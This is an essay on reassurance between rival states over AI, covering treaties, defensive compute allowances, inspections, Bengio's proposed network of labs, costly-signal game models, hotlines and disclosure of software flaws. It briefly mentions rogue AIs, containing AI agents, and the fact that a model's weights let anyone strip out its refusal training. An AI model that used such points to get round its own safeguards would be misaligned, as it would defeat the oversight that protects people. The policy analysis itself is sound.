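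The threat might affect a country's decision to sign differently from its decision to stay. A small country would have little to lose by joining MIRI's treaty, because the treaty's members claim the right to act against non-members too, and joining would bring access to chips and some protection from misuse. The United States or China could refuse without facing a credible threat of invasion, so either would need other reasons to join.

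Members would have a lot to lose by leaving the agreement. That might appeal to China, which worries about the United States writing the rules and then withdrawing. But if the United States decided to withdraw, it might also refuse to surrender its chips, and China would then have to either accept the breach or threaten a nuclear power.

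## Ways to prepare without alarming the other side

Assurances are unlikely to make a rival comfortable with a force built to disable data centres. Other preparations are easier to explain, and a state can often make an ambiguous one less worrying by carrying it out differently. Most of these changes require the state to spend money or give up some secrecy or freedom of action, and a state that plans to cheat can abuse nearly all of them.

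### Defences that are hard to turn into weapons

The simplest method is to spend first on things that can't be used to attack anyone, such as respirators, offline bank records and spare transformers. Repairing software is almost as safe, but a flaw could be used in an attack between being found and being fixed. A government could shorten that period by requiring its search teams to report every flaw to the software's maintainers within, say, two weeks, and it could forbid the teams to build working attacks. The rival could see repairs to open-source code, which are public, but not any flaws the teams kept back.

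A ban on working attacks would also slow the repairs. PHP's developers left a dangerous fault unfixed for two years, partly because nobody had shown them a working attack. A better rule might let the teams build one, send it to the maintainers and then delete it, though the rival would have to trust that the teams had deleted it.

Even stockpiling respirators is slightly ambiguous, since a state that planned to release a germ would also want to protect its own people. A state building a stockpile could reassure its rival by selling the same respirators abroad or putting part of its stock in a shared reserve, but it would then have fewer at home in the first week of an outbreak.

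Some weapons could have limits built in. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses "active shields", an idea engineer Eric Drexler put forward in 1987. An active shield can fire only in response to an attack, so its owner can't use it to strike first. A rival would need to believe that the limit is real, that nobody can remove it, and that the owner isn't also building ordinary weapons. Both sides would also have reason to fool the shield's sensors. The owner could fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and the rival could hide a real one to keep it locked. When negotiating the conditions for firing, each side would push for ones it secretly knew how to fake.

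A limit on where a weapon works is easier to build and agree on, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. A defensive AI model could similarly be limited to running on chips inside its owner's networks, with no connections outside them. The hardware would have to enforce this limit, since anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The guarantee processors that Aarne and Petrie studied might be able to enforce such a limit, but they could take several years to develop.

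### Writing defensive work into the agreement

An agreement that permits "defence" without defining it invites disputes like the one that followed the American germ projects of 2001. The agreement could instead let each party run declared clusters for defensive work, up to an agreed number of chips, and have it report each year on which models it ran and why. A standing allowance of this kind would be more predictable than the case-by-case votes in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty.

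The allowance would need to limit how the chips are used as well as how many a party has. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, perhaps between two inspections. Requiring slow connections between the chips, as already proposed for declared data centres, would make such training much harder. A party could still search code for flaws, because that mostly involves running a finished model. But defenders would need permission to retrain their own models when attacks changed.

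A cheater could use the allowance as cover, because a declared defensive laboratory is a good excuse to buy chips and hire experts in breaking into networks. Some of those experts could also work secretly on a banned project.

Even an honest government's declaration looks doubtful if one entry is missing, as the US declaration did when it omitted a germ factory in Nevada. A government would therefore need a complete register of its own projects before promising to declare them. A short, complete declaration would probably reassure a rival more than a long one with gaps.

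### Letting the rival look inside

Visits would let a rival check whether a declared laboratory does what its owner claims, but they could also show the visitors where the owner's networks are weak. Delay reduces this risk, because last year's software flaws are mostly harmless once users have installed the fixes.

A laboratory could record each flaw on the day it found it and immediately give the rival a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry, a short code that reveals nothing about the flaw but stops matching the entry if anyone edits it. A year later, visitors could choose entries at random and ask the maintainers whether the laboratory had reported those flaws to them. If the laboratory had withheld 50 of 1,000 recorded flaws, a random sample of 50 entries would include at least one of them about 93% of the time.

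Checking the log wouldn't catch a laboratory that never recorded its best finds. Visitors could compare the log with computing records or interview the staff, but a determined host could still do the secret work in another building. Russia, for example, gave foreigners real access to its civilian germ laboratories but kept the military ones closed.

Domestic oversight is a weaker substitute, but it exposes less. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons work in Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can waive normal reporting so that only a few members of Congress and their staff learn about a programme. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI. Chinese officials still couldn't see the work, but they would know that more Americans could object to it. Ending the waivers also wouldn't make the United States less secure, even if China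 did nothing in return. The paper cautions that it might suggest such weapons were on the way.

### Sharing repairs and working together

A state can also give some of its defences to the rival. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argued in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States could gain from this without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain an AI-enabled cyber incident before it spreads through the software and supply chains they share.

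Zhang and Du also pointed out why sharing is rare. Everyone benefits when a laboratory reports a failure, but the laboratory bears the burden and may show attackers where to strike. Governments have the same problem, so each would probably share too little unless both had agreed in advance on what to report.

During the Cold War, American scientists gave the Soviet Union information about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because better control of Soviet warheads made Americans safer too. Methods for containing AI agents might be the closest equivalent today. Sharing them would be riskier, since a rival that could control its agents better might also use more powerful ones sooner.

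The two countries could also run some defences jointly. A mixed team could search widely used open-source code for flaws and show each one to both governments as it was found, so that neither could save a flaw for an attack without the other knowing about it. A disloyal team member could still pass a flaw to hackers before it was fixed, and each side would learn something about the other's tools. These risks seem tolerable for public code, but no government would accept them for its military networks, and probably not for its power grid either.

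### Bengio's network of laboratories

In his 2023 essay on catastrophic risk, the source of the "Plan B" argument, Bengio proposed a much larger joint effort. Laboratories in several countries would develop safe AI systems to defend humanity against rogue ones. The laboratories would be independent nonprofits, mostly funded by governments, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set their safety standards and might pool their computing power.

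Bengio wanted several laboratories so that if one lost control of its AI, or if democracy collapsed in its country, the others would have systems of similar strength. The laboratories would also try different approaches and share what they learned.

Bengio rejected companies because investors would push for market share and discourage sharing. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. Government laboratories had a similar problem, since a government might use their discoveries against other countries or its own opponents. The members would negotiate the funding together so that no single government could attach conditions.

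A rival would have some reason to prefer the laboratories Bengio proposed to one inside a defence ministry. But Bengio also wanted their defensive methods kept confidential, because an attacker who read about a defence could design a way around it. He wanted any advances in AI capabilities kept secret too, because he expected rogue AIs to draw on the latest published research and the defensive systems had to stay ahead of it. The laboratories would also work closely with the security agencies of member countries to put their methods to use.

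The members would be democracies. Bengio argued that authoritarian governments are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI, because they lack checks and balances and mainly want to protect their own power. Countries outside the group would help set safety standards through a global body, perhaps linked to the United Nations, and would probably receive some of the safety methods, but they would not take part in the research on countermeasures. Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary of the plan, called for governance with both an international and a democratic mandate, though a group of democracies could claim the democratic mandate much more easily than the international one.

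To China, the network could look like a group of secret laboratories that build AI stronger than anything published and cooperate with the security services of rival countries. China could not check whether the laboratories obeyed the ban on seeking military dominance. A rival might accept the secrecy if it belonged to the network, or accept being excluded if the work were open.

The network could publish its budgets and chip counts, let outsiders audit its computing records, and give non-members finished defences without explaining how it made them. China could also run laboratories under the same rules and exchange results. Each of these steps would give attackers a little more to study. Auditors also couldn't tell from computing records what the members' security agencies did with the research.

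If an oversight agreement capped AI development, the network might need an exemption to build its strongest systems. China would then have a say in whether to grant it, and could ask for access in return.

### Steps an aggressor would refuse

Even a sincere attempt at reassurance can be misread. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) described a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

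In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. A step is therefore reassuring only if an aggressive state would be unwilling to take it. Political scientists call such a step a costly signal.

A state can signal that it is peaceful by giving up its collection of unrepaired software flaws, because a peaceful state loses little by this and an aggressor loses some of its weapons. A promise to use AI only for defence is a weaker signal, because an aggressor would lose nothing by making it too. So is spending a billion dollars on a safety institute, which costs both kinds of state the same.

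The step must also be safe enough for a peaceful state to risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explained Kydd's model with a two-round game. In each round, two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete. Peaceful and aggressive states both value mutual competition at 0 and cooperating while the other competes at −1. A peaceful state values mutual cooperation at 2 and taking advantage of a cooperative rival at 1. An aggressive state reverses those two values. The payoffs are the same in both rounds, except that those in the first are multiplied by *s*, which measures how much the first step matters compared with what follows.

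Let *t* be the probability each state assigns to its rival being peaceful. In a single round, a peaceful state cooperates only if *t* is at least 50%. With two rounds, it can start cooperating at a lower *t*, provided that *s* is in the right range.

An aggressor that fakes cooperation in the first round gives up *s*, whether or not its rival is peaceful. In the second round it gains 2 if the rival is peaceful, or 2*t* on average, where *t* is the probability that the rival is peaceful. It therefore won't fake cooperation if *s* is above 2*t*. A peaceful state that cooperates in the first round gains *s* + 2 if its rival is peaceful and loses *s* if not, so it will cooperate if *s* is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

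| Trust at the start | Aggressor refuses if the step matters more than | Peaceful state accepts if it matters less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |

In theory, some step always works, however low the trust. But at 10% trust, the range of steps that work is so narrow that a government would need luck to find one, especially as it can only guess at its rival's values.

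Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Cooperative first moves built trust, and they worked best when the first round mattered a moderate amount, but the effect was much smaller than the model predicts. Many peaceful pairs still ended up competing, and low trust at the start made reassurance harder. Governments have more time and better advice than laboratory volunteers, but they have much more to lose from trusting the wrong rival.

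*Demonstrating Restraint* examines a further difficulty that AI adds. If a state expects AI to give it overwhelming power, then even an aggressive state would make almost any sacrifice now to avoid being attacked before then. Money already spent would not restrain it later, and new leaders might not share the intentions of those who signalled restraint. Even handing over software flaws would reassure a rival only briefly, because a better model may find new ones within months, and the state would have to keep handing them over.

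According to the paper, arrangements that would penalise a state for breaking its word are more promising. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A state with very powerful AI might be able to take the chips back by force, or might no longer need them. The paper describes such an arrangement as very unlikely today. But it says more modest signals should help when a rival is unsure whether AI can bring overwhelming power, which seems closer to the present situation.

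### Hotlines and advance warnings

Confidence-building measures require much less sacrifice, so an aggressor would usually be willing to join them, and joining reveals little about a rival's intentions. They are mainly useful for preventing accidents and misunderstandings. In Lonergan's assessment, the new US-China channel for AI incidents leaves the balance of AI power unchanged, but it could make each country less opaque to the other and reduce the risk that an accident escalates. Both governments say they want this. A Chinese position paper of 2021 warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", and Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

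US and Chinese experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The proposals in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* include putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping consequential cyberattacks under human control, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

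Lonergan suggested looking to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, because messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other, and their navies met regularly to discuss incidents. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states were expected to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. In 1986 the Stockholm agreement lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period and allowed inspections that the host could not refuse.

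The measures on troop exercises went from voluntary notices to compulsory inspections in 11 years. This resembles Kydd's advice to start with small stakes, though better relations under Gorbachev also helped.

States could adopt similar measures for AI. A state could announce a national test of its automated network defences so that its rival does not mistake the activity for preparations to attack. The two countries could also agree to keep AI agents out of each other's hospitals and nuclear networks, much as their ships keep a safe distance from each other. But a captain can see a foreign destroyer and knows who owns it, while a government may learn only days later that an agent came from one of its own companies.

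The countries would also have to decide what to report. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao takes up another scholar's point that there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any type of AI-powered military crisis. Alert thresholds would therefore have to be rough guesses at first, and too many alerts about trivial failures could lead officials to ignore a serious one.

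A government could abuse the channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident, or by not answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Attaching technical records to each alert would make a false excuse harder to maintain, but would also reveal something about the model involved. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, thought that talks on military AI could at best prevent AI from causing crises and help leaders keep tensions from escalating into conflict. That would be worth having even if the two sides didn't trust each other more.

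### A flaw in software that both sides use

A state would have to choose between secrecy and reassurance if its AI found a serious flaw, apparently unknown to others, in a free program that runs servers in both its own country and its rival's. The state could keep the flaw secret, repair only its own servers, or tell the rival and the program's maintainers. The US government already weighs disclosure against secrecy case by case, in a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

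Keeping a security flaw secret preserves a tool for spying or attack, but leaves every server at home exposed. If the tool is worth 20 units, and there is a 30% chance that an attacker finds the flaw and uses it to do 100 units of damage, the expected loss is 30 units, which is more than the tool is worth.

It is hard for a state to repair only its own systems quietly. Anyone who obtains the repaired code can compare it with the old version and find the flaw, so the state might give the repair only to government offices and the most important companies. In this example, the damage from an attack falls to 40, but leaks raise the chance of an attack to 50%. The flaw is only half as likely to stay useful as a weapon. If the rival discovers the repair, it will learn that the state protected itself and left the rival's servers open. That may alarm the rival more than plain secrecy, because a state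 preparing to use the flaw would do the same.

Disclosing a software flaw publicly makes it much less useful as a weapon. Attackers can study the published fix, so the chance of an attack is again 50%, but most servers are safe by then and the damage is only 10.

| Choice | Value as a weapon | Expected loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Repair at home only | 10 | 20 | −10 |
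| Tell the rival and the maintainers | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Disclosure is the best choice for this state, and would be even if it earned no goodwill. An aggressor that valued the weapon at 60 would stay silent, because it would gain 30 by keeping the secret and lose 5 by disclosing it. Disclosure is therefore a costly signal in Kydd's sense. Silence is harder to interpret, because secrecy is the better choice for any state that values the weapon above 25, and that might include a peaceful country with an ambitious spy agency.

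The state should tell the maintainers about the flaw first, because they have to write the repair. Once the repair is ready, the state should send it with a warning to the rival and the large hosting companies at the same hour. A rival that heard earlier could attack servers that nobody could yet protect. Public release should follow soon after, because news of a flaw can leak, as it did with PHP.

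The rival may still be suspicious. It can read the patch's source code to check that it contains no trap, but it can't tell whether the state has disclosed the only flaw it knows about or one of a hundred. An aggressor could disclose flaws it no longer needed and keep the most useful ones secret.

A rival can roughly check whether a state is reporting all the flaws it finds by searching the same software. If the state's AI finds about 80% of the flaws in a program and the state reports them all, about 80% of the flaws the rival finds independently should already be in the state's reports. If only 30% are, either the state is worse at searching than the rival thought or it is withholding many of the flaws it finds. The check works better for common flaws than for the few rare ones that an attacker would most want to save.

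Disclosing a flaw in software that only the rival uses would be a much stronger signal, because the disclosing state would get no protection in return, but few intelligence agencies would agree to it.
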